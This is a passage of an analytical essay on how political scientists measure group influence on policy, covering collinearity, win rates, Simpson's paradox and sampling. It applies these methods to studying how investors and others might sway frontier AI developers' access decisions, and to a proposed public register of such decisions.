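| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

The second row is weak evidence for reversing the study's conclusion, although it appears to show citizens in charge and elites irrelevant. Random error lowers the correlation between two measures, so correcting for it raises the correlation. Gilens estimated that about 82% of the variation in the public's measured preferences was genuine. If the figure is similar for each income group, the corrected correlation is 0.94 / 0.82, or about 1.15, but no correlation can exceed 1. This correction alone is therefore inconsistent with the data. Making both corrections brings the correlation back below 1 but leaves it very high, and the coefficients become absurd.

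Enns concludes that the preferences are too highly correlated to show whether policy responds more to one income group than another. This is a convincing objection to the claim that average citizens have no independent influence, since a small change in the correction for shared error can make their estimated effect positive or negative. It is a little too strong for the comparison between the groups, because adoption follows the views of the 90th percentile somewhat more closely than those of the median, and in the formula above, elites keep the larger coefficient however much shared error the researcher removes. But the difference in correlation is modest and an omitted cause could explain it, so it falls far short of showing that one group has influence and the other has none.

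The result for interest groups hardly changes from row to row because their positions are only weakly correlated with what either income group wants. Collinearity is therefore not a reason to doubt this result, though an omitted cause could be.

### When everyone wants the release

Preferences about access to AI are likely to overlap in the same way. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the company expected to earn money from it. Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, could expect to earn money too, and large customers wanted a better model. If a researcher recorded all of them as supporters, the decision would match every group's wishes, and adding more releases like it to the data would not help separate one group's influence from another's.

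There are also far fewer decisions to study than in Gilens's data. If a researcher found 50 access decisions on which the positions of an investor and the large customers were known, and those positions had a correlation of 0.94, each one's influence could be estimated about as precisely as from six decisions on which their positions were uncorrelated. Their combined influence would be easier to estimate than either one's share. Even the combined estimate would require separating their influence from the developer's own preference, which is probably similar to theirs and which outsiders usually infer from the decision itself.

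Measuring one group's wishes less accurately than another's would also bias the results. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs is Harder than You Think* (2019) explains that including an imperfectly measured variable in a regression only partly controls for it, and that any difference between a proxy and what it stands for counts as measurement error. Customers often complain in public, whereas an investor can state its wishes in a private call. If the two usually agree and the record of the investor's position is much less accurate, the regression will tend to attribute some of the investor's influence to customers.

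Relying on the press could also introduce shared errors. If one news story wrongly reports that both Amazon and Anthropic favoured a restriction, the mistake enters both records and makes the two companies look more alike. To check for this, researchers could adapt Gilens's method by taking each company's position from two independent sources and seeing whether the companies agree more when both positions come from the same source. This would need dozens of well-documented decisions, and the results would still depend on the few cases in which the companies wanted different things.

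## What goes wrong when only disagreements are counted?

If two groups usually want the same thing, an obvious way to separate their influence is to drop the cases where they agree. Dahl's test for a ruling elite relied on disagreements, as does Gilens and Page's claim that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. Other researchers counted the winners in the same 1,779 proposals and found that the affluent (people at the 90th income percentile) won only slightly more often than people with median incomes when the two disagreed.

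### Who wins when majorities disagree?

In *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted an income group as favouring a proposal if more than half of its members supported it. Majorities of the affluent and the middle-income group agreed on 1,594 proposals, or nearly 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times (53%) and the middle-income group 87 times (47%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Of those 185, 101 were proposals on which the two groups' support differed by at least ten percentage points, and the affluent got their way on 56 of them and the middle-income group on 45.

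Omar Bashir had reported the same 47% in the 2015 paper that contained his simulation. He also looked at cases where one income group was opposed by both the other income group and the interest groups. The affluent got their way in 32% of the cases where they were the group opposed, and the middle-income group did in 30% of its cases.

A lead of 11 wins over 22 years is one extra win every two years, and that may be too high. Bashir noted that the nine or more questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement each count as a separate win for the affluent. If nine of them are among the 185 cases, counting the agreement once would cut the lead to three.

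Allen-West (2016) describes a debate in which Wlezien called these disagreements a coin flip. Page drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, stressing that even when 80% of average citizens favour a change, they get it only about 40% of the time.

### Why a win rate does not measure influence

Most proposed changes don't happen, so anyone who opposes a change usually gets the outcome they want. If a developer rejected 80% of applicants to a restricted AI programme, an investor that objected to every applicant would get its preferred outcome 80% of the time, even if the developer ignored the investor completely.

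The government adopted only 60 of the 185 disputed proposals, which made winning easier for the group that opposed more of them. The middle-income group opposed 107 and the affluent opposed 78. If the government had picked 60 proposals at random, the middle-income group would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87. The actual result was the reverse, so a win rate near 50% conceals a small advantage for the affluent.

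Adoption rates avoid this problem. Branham and colleagues found that the government adopted 37% of the disputed proposals favoured by the affluent and 26% of those favoured by the middle-income group. They called the difference statistically significant (p = 0.05), but a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. Their figures for all 1,779 proposals allow a fuller comparison.

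| | Majority of the affluent opposed | Majority of the affluent in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the middle-income group opposed | 143 of 616 adopted (23%) | 40 of 107 adopted (37%) |
| Majority of the middle-income group in favour | 20 of 78 adopted (26%) | 385 of 978 adopted (39%) |

When most affluent people support a policy, its adoption rate is about 14 percentage points higher, whichever side the middle-income group takes. When most middle-income people support it, the rate is only about 2 points higher. The data behind the "coin flip" therefore look much like Gilens and Page's original result. However, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, and something other than the influence of the affluent could explain why adoption follows their views.

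In *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?*, Bowman (2020) made this kind of comparison systematically, using 22 definitions of disagreement. Bowman judged win rates unreliable and preferred to compare adoption rates when the groups agreed with those when they disagreed. When they disagreed, the preferences of the affluent had a significant effect on adoption, and those of the middle-income group did not.

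A group can also win without influence. *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens 2015), a reply to an earlier article by Enns, argued that average citizens may benefit from victories they did nothing to cause. It added that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that giving the middle-income group the same success rate would change only about 20 outcomes. Both can be right, because Enns was asking how satisfied people should be with policy and Gilens was asking who causes it.

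Counting majorities also loses information, because 51% support and 90% support count the same. When majorities of both groups favoured a proposal, the government adopted it 44% of the time if the affluent supported it more strongly and 35% of the time if the middle-income group did. When both majorities were opposed, the rates were 28% and 17%. Branham and colleagues concluded that Gilens and Page's result comes mostly from these differences in strength of support on proposals where the majorities agree.

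### The preference-gap method

In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens had used a method that takes account of enthusiasm. He kept every proposal with a preference gap (the difference between two groups' support) of more than ten percentage points, even if majorities of both groups were on the same side. He then measured policy's responsiveness to each group, which is the slope relating the group's support to the chance of adoption.

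On 723 proposals, support among the affluent differed enough from support among people at the 10th income percentile (the low-income group) to count as disagreement. For these proposals, the slope relating support to the log-odds of adoption was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the low-income group. As support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, the estimated chance of adoption rises from 20% to 47%, while the same rise in low-income support increases it only from 34% to 35%. Across all 1,779 proposals, the slopes had been 0.49 and 0.31, so removing the cases of near-agreement seemed to show that the low-income group had no influence at all.

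Counting only disagreements can mislead. A reader's comment on *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives a simple example. Groups A and B have equal influence, because a policy's chance of adoption is always the average of their levels of support.

| Proposal | Support in A | Support in B | Chance of adoption |
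|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Each extra point of support in A really adds half a point to the chance of adoption. A straight line fitted to all four proposals has a slope of about 0.69 on A's support, which is too high because A and B tend to agree, so the slope includes some of B's influence. When the line is fitted to only the two disagreements, the slope is zero, because A's support rises from 30% to 70% while B's falls by the same amount and cancels the effect.

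When two groups' support moves in exactly opposite directions, the slope for A equals A's effect minus B's effect. This difference shows which group has more influence but not whether either has any. If officials followed B and ignored A, the chances of adoption for the two disputed proposals would be 70% and 30%. The slope for A would then be −1, as if officials were deliberately acting against A.

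This example cannot fully explain Gilens's result, because it gives a slope of zero for both groups and he found a slope near zero for only one. The two groups' support also still had a correlation of 0.60 across his 723 proposals, because a proposal with 80% support in one group and 65% in the other counts as a gap. Something must have raised the estimate for the affluent and lowered the estimate for the low-income group.

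### Simpson's paradox

Enns argues that the cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship holds within each part of the data but vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined. Here, one part is the proposals that the affluent favour more than the low-income group does, and the other is the proposals that the affluent favour less.

Three patterns in the data combine to produce the paradox. First, because of the minimum gap, the low-income group's support must be above 10% on proposals it favours more than the affluent do, and below 90% on proposals it favours less. Second, the proposals that the affluent favour more outnumber those they favour less. Third, the government adopts the proposals that the affluent favour more at a higher rate, even when the level of support is the same.

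An invented example shows the effect.

| Kind of proposal | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent favour it more | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Affluent favour it more | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Affluent favour it less | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Affluent favour it less | 80% | 60% | 35% |

Within each kind, a proposal with 20 points more low-income support has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But a line fitted to all four proposals is flat. The proposals with the least low-income support are those the affluent favour more, and their higher adoption rate hides the upward slope.

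### Enns's three tests

Enns first checked whether the preference-gap method could find unequal influence where the slopes were equal. He created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the preferences of the low-income and affluent groups had the same averages, ranges and overlap as in Gilens's data. Both groups had a true slope of 0.164. He also gave a bonus to every proposal that the affluent favoured more, as in the real data. The method's median estimates were −0.01 for the low-income group and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46.

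The simulation shows that the method can miss a real slope, but the two simulated groups are equal only in their slopes. Without the bonus, they would be almost interchangeable, and the method would be unlikely to rank one far above the other. If the bonus exists because officials listen to the affluent, the groups do not have equal influence.

For the second test, Enns matched proposals in the real data. He paired proposals that the affluent favoured more with proposals that they favoured less but that had similar support, and dropped those without a partner. This removed nearly all proposals with support below 20% or above 80%, so the two kinds now covered the same range. Some of the dropped proposals were chosen at random, so he repeated the matching 1,000 times. The supplement to Enns gives median slopes of 0.44 for the low-income group and 0.31 for the affluent.

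The third test kept all 723 proposals and added a variable to the regression for whether the affluent favoured the proposal more than the low-income group did. Enns calls this variable the group intercept, because it gives the two kinds of proposal separate lines at different heights. The slope for the low-income group rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the slope for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. When half of the low-income group supports a proposal, its estimated chance of adoption is about 45% if the affluent favour it more and about 20% if they favour it less.

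The method gives odd results for other groups too. Two studies that applied it to men and women found that women's preferences had no relationship with policy or a negative one, and Enns found no responsiveness to Democrats or independents. Federal policy is unlikely to have ignored Democrats for two decades, since they controlled the House of Representatives for much of that time. These results disappear when Enns uses matching or adds the group intercept. They are good evidence that a near-zero slope from this method does not show a lack of influence.

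### Why the repaired method cannot settle the matter

Enns ran further simulations in which only one group had any influence, and applied matching to each simulated dataset. He does not claim to have shown that policy responds to the low-income group.

| True slope, low-income group | True slope, affluent | Estimated slope after matching, low-income group | Estimated slope after matching, affluent |
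|---|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are nearly the same in all three cases. A group that officials completely ignore appears to have as much influence as the group they obey. Adding the group intercept instead of matching causes the same problem.

The invented example of Simpson's paradox shows why. Its chances of adoption fit the assumption that only the affluent matter, because each chance equals half of affluent support, plus 10 points if the affluent favour the proposal more than the low-income group does or 5 points if they favour it less. The assumption that only the low-income group matters fits equally well. Each chance also equals half of that group's support, plus 20 points for proposals the affluent favour more or minus 5 points for those they favour less. Within each kind of proposal, the two groups'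 support rises and falls together, so the table can't be used to separate their influence.

The preference-gap method is meant to avoid collinearity by selecting proposals on which the groups differ. It reduces the collinearity, but a correlation of 0.60 remains, largely because of proposals that both groups like or both dislike. Raising the minimum gap would help only if enough proposals were left and the groups differed in both directions and at many levels of support.

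### Does policy follow the public as a whole?

Because the income groups are too alike to separate, Enns also treated the public as a single group and compared it with organised interests. He put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and used logistic regression. The log-odds coefficients for adoption were 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. Moving from the lowest to the highest support in the data multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22 for the public and about 11 for business groups. The difference between the public and business coefficients is not statistically significant.

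Public opinion is almost uncorrelated with the positions of business groups (−0.07) and only weakly correlated with those of mass-based groups (0.13), so collinearity is not a serious problem. The model is therefore fairly good evidence that policy moves with public opinion even when business positions stay the same. It also fits many earlier studies, although Enns accepts that nobody can know whether it is the true model.

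Enns's model does not show whose opinions matter within the public. The public's support correlates at 0.95 with that of the affluent, so Gilens and Page's objection to earlier studies applies here too. The model is evidence against the idea that business groups alone decide policy, but it does not help settle the dispute about average citizens.

### Is the higher adoption rate an advantage?

In the blog post, Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed. The government still adopts proposals more often when the affluent like them more than other people do, which Gelman thought was much like the usual understanding of Gilens's work. He also thought people had always taken statements such as "politicians listen to rich people, not you" to be relative. Enns replied that much of the coverage had taken the finding of no influence literally, and that this matters because it implies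 that ordinary people cannot change policy.

Enns also doubted that the bonus helps the affluent. In 1986, a pollster asked about cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Only 17% of the affluent supported the cut, but even fewer of the low-income group did (6%), so it is the kind of proposal that the government adopts more often. A higher chance of adoption hardly benefits the affluent when 83% of them oppose the cut. Conversely, 81% of the affluent supported aid for able students who could not afford college, but even more of the low-income group did (94%), so this is the kind of proposal that the government adopts less often.

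One of Gelman's readers found this argument strange and thought the bonus was plainly an advantage. The counts from Branham and colleagues allow a rough check for the affluent and the middle-income group. Suppose the government had adopted proposals the affluent were keener on at the same rate as those the middle-income group was keener on. Where majorities of both groups agreed, it would have adopted about 41 fewer proposals they wanted and about 39 fewer they opposed. Both groups would have shared these gains and losses, which nearly cancel. So any advantage the affluent had over the middle-income group must come mainly from the 185 cases where their majorities disagreed.

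The bonus could reflect influence even if officials don't know how the two groups' support differs. Enns called it implausible that officials would pay attention to this difference, partly because they don't have such detailed data. But among proposals with equal low-income support, those that the affluent favour more than low-income people do also have more affluent support than the rest, so officials who simply followed the affluent would adopt them more often.

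That can explain only part of the bonus, because the bonus remains when affluent support is held constant. When 50% of the affluent support a proposal, Enns's estimates imply a 38% chance of adoption if low-income support is lower and 24% if it is higher. Polling errors that affect both groups could account for some of this difference, as could interest groups, billionaires or officials' own opinions, if these tend to agree with the affluent. Gelman's earlier research on American states found that differences between Republican and Democratic states tracked the views of upper-income voters more closely than those of lower-income voters. Politicians' positions could therefore match upper-income opinion without responding to it.

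If the bonus comes from one of these other causes, the affluent will sometimes get policies they like without having influence in Dahl's sense. Gilens and Page do not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 paper. They could point out that the comparison of majorities across all 1,779 proposals still favours the affluent and doesn't rely on preference gaps. Enns could answer that this comparison has the same problem with omitted causes.

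More data of the same kind would not resolve this. Enns recommends other approaches, including case studies, field experiments and audit studies, in which researchers send officials nearly identical requests that appear to come from different kinds of people. In an experiment, the researcher changes only who is asking, so a difference in the response cannot come from the officials' own opinion of the request.

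## How could the test be run on access decisions?

Gilens and Page could study 1,779 proposals because pollsters had already asked the public about them and the government's response was on record. Nobody has compiled similar data on access to frontier AI. A researcher would have to decide what to collect, then persuade developers, investors or applicants to share much of it.

### What counts as one decision

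The most useful unit is one applicant's request for one model on one date. A looser unit could combine different decisions, because Anthropic might refuse a company Claude Mythos Preview in April, admit it in June and sell it a general model throughout. If a developer allows quick reapplication, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program, a persistent company could also appear in the data ten times. The researcher could count only first applications, or record whether each applicant had access 90 days after first applying, but has to choose a rule before seeing the results.

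The outcome can be a yes or no, or it can also include the tier of access and the length of the wait. Silence should count as a refusal after a set time, since a developer can turn a company away by never replying.

Rule changes need a separate dataset, with one entry per proposed change, such as closing a programme to individuals or serving a new country. These proposals resemble the policy proposals Gilens studied more closely than admissions decisions do. They are also much rarer than admissions decisions, but each affects many applicants. Both datasets should keep decisions everyone agreed on, because Enns showed that dropping them can create Simpson's paradox.

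### Who wanted what, and when

For each decision, the researcher needs to know what six kinds of actor wanted before the developer made up its mind.

| Actor | Where a dated record might exist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reviewers' scores from before any outsider made contact | Staff may already be guessing what the owners want |
| Owners | Board papers, letters, consultations required by contract | Usually private |
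| Cloud suppliers | Referrals from account managers | May reflect the customer's wishes more than the supplier's |
| Government | Directives, letters, review files | Often classified |
| Customers | Applications, complaints | Unhappy customers write more often |
| Public | Opinion polls | Few people have a view on one applicant |

The developer's own preference matters most. If reviewers score each application before anyone outside contacts them, those scores best approximate what the developer would have done alone. Public opinion is worth collecting only for rule changes. De Bruycker took public opinion into account for six European climate policy issues, combining data from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, with surveys of lobbyists and 737 statements in the news media.

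Positions that people state after a decision can be badly misleading. Suppose 40 similar companies apply, an investor privately backs 20 of them, and the developer admits 10 of those and 10 of the rest. Both groups have a 50% success rate, so there is no sign of influence. Afterwards, the investor publicly congratulates eight admitted companies it had not backed and stops mentioning eight rejected companies it had. A researcher who relies on the investor's public statements will count 18 admissions among the 20 companies it "supported" and two among the other 20. This gap of 80 percentage points comes entirely from the investor changing its story, as Dahl's chameleon does.

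### The missing refusals

A list of successful applicants can't show whether a developer favoured or disfavoured any of them, because it omits the applicants who were rejected. Suppose a restricted programme has 200 members, and 40 of them are customers of a cloud company that owns part of the developer. If 50 of the cloud company's customers and 750 other organisations applied, the programme accepted 80% of the customers and 21% of the others. If 400 customers and 400 others applied, the rates were 10% and 40%.

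Outsiders are in this position with Project Glasswing. Anthropic said its June expansion followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. So several groups could have influenced the list, but there are no figures on how many candidates each put forward.

Even a complete list of refusals would leave out organisations that never applied. Imagine 100 companies with ties to an investor and 100 equally suitable companies without them. All the connected companies apply, and 60 get access. Only 20 of the unconnected companies apply, and 12 get access. The success rate is 60% for both groups of applicants, yet five times as many connected companies have access. If many of the 80 companies that didn't apply stayed away because they expected to be refused, the investor's position has had an effect much like U.S. Steel's in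 Gary, but not if they stayed away because they had no use for the model.

A researcher could start from an independent list of organisations that might reasonably want access, such as hospitals, power companies and maintainers of widely used software, and ask a random sample whether they had considered applying. *Structural lobbying power?*, a 2026 article in *Policy Studies Journal*, notes a similar gap in lobbying research, where most studies cover only the issues on which a group actively lobbies. The article compares groups' perceived success at different levels of lobbying activity.

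### Sampling ordinary cases

Newspaper stories are the easiest way to find access decisions, and probably the worst, because reporters write about decisions that somebody contested. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) faced the same problem in Washington and found a good way to avoid it in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Gilens and Page used this team's data on lobbying resources to check their own count of interest groups.

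US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file reports listing the subjects they work on. The team drew organisations at random from these reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue they had most recently worked on. This meant that lobbyists couldn't pick a famous victory, and each organisation contributed only one issue, however many it worked on. The resulting sample had 98 issues, which the team followed for about four years.

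Many of the 98 issues were obscure. One concerned payments to social workers who treat patients in nursing homes. Twelve had no newspaper coverage and more than 70% had no television coverage, so a sample taken from the news would have looked very different and made lobbying look more dramatic. Nothing had changed on 68 of the issues after two years, or on 58 after four.

Baumgartner and colleagues thought they had probably undercounted matters that only courts or agencies handle, because lobbyists in a company's government relations office mostly deal with Congress. A survey of policy staff at cloud companies would similarly miss the account manager who calls a developer to request access for a customer, and such calls may be the more common form of influence.

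### Did the richer side win?

For each issue, the team grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and compared the sides' resources. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008) presents the results to a class of students.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| High-level government allies | 78% | 23 |
| Recent former officials working as lobbyists | 63% | 35 |
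| Mid-level government allies | 60% | 48 |
| Business finances | 53% | 34 |
| Lobbying expenditure | 52% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 50% | 58 |

On the measures of money, the richer side won only slightly more than half the time. But a win rate is a poor measure of influence, for the reasons discussed with Gilens's data, and money plays a larger role in the team's regressions. A side defending existing policy had a 76% chance of success after two years if its advantage in resources was small (at the 20th percentile) and 94% if it was large (at the 80th). For sides seeking change, the chances were 17% and 32%, but that gap had nearly disappeared after four years. The president's position mattered more than resources. Defenders of existing policy succeeded 88% of the time when the administration wasn't pushing for change and 29% when it was.

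Baumgartner argues that money can matter a great deal to policy without predicting how policy changes. If policy reflects the balance of power plus chance, then a change in policy reflects a change in that balance plus chance. The balance hardly moves over a few years, so the changes look random. The rich may already have what they want. The link between money and winning is also weaker because well-funded campaigns tend to provoke well-funded responses, and because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. For example, telephone companies recruited consumer groups to their campaign against a tax on phone bills, so they all got the same result.

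If an investor secured the access rules it wanted when it first signed a contract with an AI developer, it has no reason to ask for changes later. A study that looked only at rule changes would then wrongly find that the investor had no influence. The dataset therefore needs to include the rules in force at the start and who helped write them.

The 78% figure for high-level allies is uncertain because it rests on 23 issues, and a draft of the book from four months before the class put it at 45% of 31 issues. Causation may also run partly the other way. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, used the same data to study when officials become leading advocates on an issue. They argued that officials have little time and spend it where they expect to succeed, joining sides that already have plenty of resources and prominent supporters. Some of the powerful allies may therefore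 have joined sides that were already likely to win. An investor close to an access decision could also back the side it expects to win, which would make its influence look larger than it was.

### Thirty candidates for eleven places

In an invented example, a researcher obtains a complete list of the 30 companies that applied for 11 places in a restricted programme. Five of them own shares in the developer, and four of those five get in (80%). Of the other 25, seven get in (28%).

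A gap of 52 points looks like favouritism, but it could also arise by chance. If the developer had drawn the 11 names from a hat, at least four of the five investors would have been among them in 4.7% of draws. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, and the result is just under the conventional threshold of 5%. A researcher who tested ten unrelated kinds of tie, none of which mattered, would have up to a 40% chance of finding at least one result below 5% by chance.

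Then the researcher notices that all five investors run major computing platforms, and so do five of the other candidates.

| | Investors | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Run a major platform | 4 of 5 admitted (80%) | 4 of 5 admitted (80%) |
| Do not | No candidates | 3 of 20 admitted (15%) |
| Total | 4 of 5 admitted (80%) | 7 of 25 admitted (28%) |

The gap is zero among platform operators. Investors did better overall because they were all platform operators, which the developer usually admitted whether or not they had invested. Comparing only platform operators is right if running a platform is a confounder, meaning that it makes a company both more likely to invest and more likely to get access for reasons unconnected with the investment. For example, if the developer decided to favor platforms on security grounds before talking to its investors, the original 52-point gap doesn't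 measure their influence.

The same adjustment hides influence if the investors are the reason the criterion exists. Suppose the developer had planned to draw lots, giving every candidate a 37% chance, until its investors persuaded it to put platforms first. Their advice more than doubled their own chances, but it did the same for five competitors that had never invested, so the gap among platform operators is still zero. The adjustment also hides influence if the developer admits the investors as a favour and then admits their competitors to avoid looking biased.

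No statistical test can distinguish between these explanations, because they produce the same table. The researcher needs to know when the developer adopted the criterion, who drafted it and whom they consulted. The criterion therefore belongs in the second dataset, which covers rule changes.

The gap of zero is also very uncertain. With only five companies in each group, the usual margin of error is roughly 50 percentage points either way. If one more investor and one fewer competitor had received access, the gap would have been 40 points. Every investor in the example has a platform, so the 20 smaller companies provide no evidence about how investing would have affected companies like them.

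### Two hundred admissions that count as eight

A larger programme may not solve the problem of small numbers, because developers may admit companies in groups, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. If a developer chooses a group of companies at one meeting under one set of priorities, those choices are not separate pieces of evidence.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

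Here m is the number of cases in each batch and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same batch. ρ is 0 when cases in the same batch are no more alike than cases in different batches, and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

Suppose a developer admitted 200 companies in four batches of 50, and a researcher wants to estimate the share with ties to an investor. If the correlation within batches, ρ, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 200 admissions carry about as much information as eight independent ones. If half the companies had ties, the margin of error would be about 35 percentage points either way, but a researcher who ignored the batches would calculate 7. By comparison, a study needs almost 100 independent decisions in each of two groups to have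 an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40%.

The penalty is severe for questions about anything that varies from one batch to the next, such as which rule was in force or who was in charge. It is much smaller for a comparison between investors and other applicants in the same batch, because whatever the batch had in common affected both groups. This is another reason to obtain the refusals, since a full list of who was considered in each batch would let researchers make this comparison. Four batches are also too few to estimate ρ reliably, so a careful study would report its results for several values of ρ.

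### What studies of AI policy have tried

Nobody appears to have run this test on access decisions, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare what AI companies asked governments for with what they got. Many concern the US AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 after inviting comments in February and March. The comments are useful because they are public, dated and written before the plan was published.

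Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, classified all 10,068 of them before the plan appeared. They read 45 closely and had a language model sort the full set by type of organisation and by outlook, for example "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, two models from different companies agreed on the type of organisation about 99% of the time and on outlook about 85% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent, but both models could make the same mistakes. The labels are also too broad for measuring influence, since no one can check whether a government adopted "accelerationism". Recording a single position for "industry" would be a mistake, because the study found that older technology suppliers tended to stress responsible use, while the leading AI developers and internet platforms, except Anthropic, mostly wanted speed.

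Two other papers compared requests with the outcome. IAPP's *AI in every home*, from an association of privacy professionals, compared comments from 755 organisations with the finished plan. The plan met requests for AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and business, but not requests for a privacy law, guidance on copyright or limits on high-risk uses. Its attack on "woke AI" came mostly from the administration itself. The comparison was informal and didn't test whether the comments influenced the plan, but it included failed requests as well as successful ones.

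*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University, went further and concluded that AI companies had shaped the plan. It matched provisions of the plan to the companies' comments and argued that the similarities were not a coincidence, because agencies are legally required to consider comments. But that requirement applies to binding regulations, and the plan is advisory. Officials can also consider a comment without changing their decision. The deregulatory parts of the plan are especially weak evidence, since President Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to AI in January, before the comments were submitted.

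The paper's best evidence concerns a more specific request. Meta asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, and the plan proposed exploring one. Officials are less likely to have thought of an unusual legal device on their own than to have wanted less regulation in general. Dinesh also reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls in some form, but the plan called for stricter enforcement. Still, starting from the plan's provisions and looking for matching requests can miss requests that were refused. It would be better to list every request each company made, find out what share succeeded, and do the same for other commenters.

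Agreement between a rule and a group's wishes does not by itself show that the group controlled the regulator, a point that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) takes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. *DOCKET* (2026), which covers US regulation in general, links each proposed rule to the comments on it and the final rule. A language model then labels whether the agency took up each suggestion, responded to it, merely addressed the same topic or rejected it. The proposed rule serves as a baseline because it records what the agency intended before it read the comments. A change towards a comment is therefore much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the comment and the final text, although the agency might have changed its mind for other reasons.

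Developers could allow the same comparison for access rules by publishing drafts. Microsoft's AI division did something close to this in September 2026, when it opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. An investor could still call the developer instead of commenting publicly, so the method would measure public pressure better than private pressure.

None of these comparisons would detect influence on how officials think about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for such influence in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The study draws on Lukes and identifies the assumptions about AI that dominated the discussion, particularly those that companies had promoted. This can show which ideas came up in the hearings, but senators may have held the same ideas before any company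 expressed them.

### A public register of decisions

Baumgartner's team could draw a random sample only because the law requires lobbyists to file reports. No equivalent reports exist for access decisions, and the obvious substitute would be a register kept by developers.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal. It calls for every consequential decision about a frontier system to have a named owner and a written record that exists before anyone acts on the decision. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The proposal is about keeping humans in control of AI, so it would need changes before it could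 be used to measure influence.

| | *Who Can Say No?* | What a study of influence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Training, release and deployment | Every application and every change to the access rules |
| People recorded | The decision's owner and anyone who challenged it | Also investors, suppliers and officials who made contact |
| Timing | Objections recorded before the decision | Outsiders' wishes and reviewers' scores recorded before the decision |
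| Public part | Who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it, what happened | Numbers of applications and refusals, by type of applicant and tie to the developer |

The most useful part of Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal is its insistence on timing. They warn that if a company logs objections after a decision, the record will show that it listened to dissent but not that dissent could have changed anything. Logging an investor's request after the decision would create the same problem. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A count of decisions that changed after an investor called would come close to Dahl's measure, provided that the record showed what the reviewers had been planning to decide before the call.

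Confidentiality is a serious objection to publishing individual cases. A list of hospitals that a developer had refused would reveal which ones lack the best defensive tools. *Who Can Say No?* would keep sensitive evidence with the supervisor, and publishing only totals would avoid most of the danger. But independent researchers can't check for confounders with totals alone, so they would need supervised access to the full records.

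A harder problem is that people behave differently when they know someone is keeping a record. An investor that expects its calls to appear in a register can raise the matter over dinner instead, or say nothing and trust the developer to guess what it wants. The register would then make influence look smaller without reducing it. Supervisors could compare entries with emails and calendars, but this would be expensive and would still miss private conversations held in person.

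Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer could start publishing a register on its own, because doing so gives away no technical secrets and doesn't require the company to slow down. They expect customers to prefer a developer whose decisions they can defend, but accept that this will happen only if customers ask. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their fifty historical precedents, from football referees to flight recorders, are better evidence that similar devices exist elsewhere than that this one would work.

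The incentives are worse for a register of admissions. The developer in the invented example would have to report that it admitted 80% of its investors and 28% of everyone else, which would attract the attention of competition lawyers. It might have a good explanation, but publishing nothing would be safer. A developer is unlikely to publish such figures unless a regulator requires them from all its competitors too. The US government already helps to review applications to Anthropic's top tier and could keep dated records of them. It also has its own views about who should get access, so someone else would need to be able to check the records.

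## Can experiments or sudden changes isolate an owner's influence?

Even a complete register of access decisions would not show why an investor supported particular applicants. If the investor backed only strong applicants, a regression could overstate its influence. The regression could also understate the influence of an investor that calls only when the developer is about to refuse someone, since many of those applicants may still be refused even if every call improves their chances.

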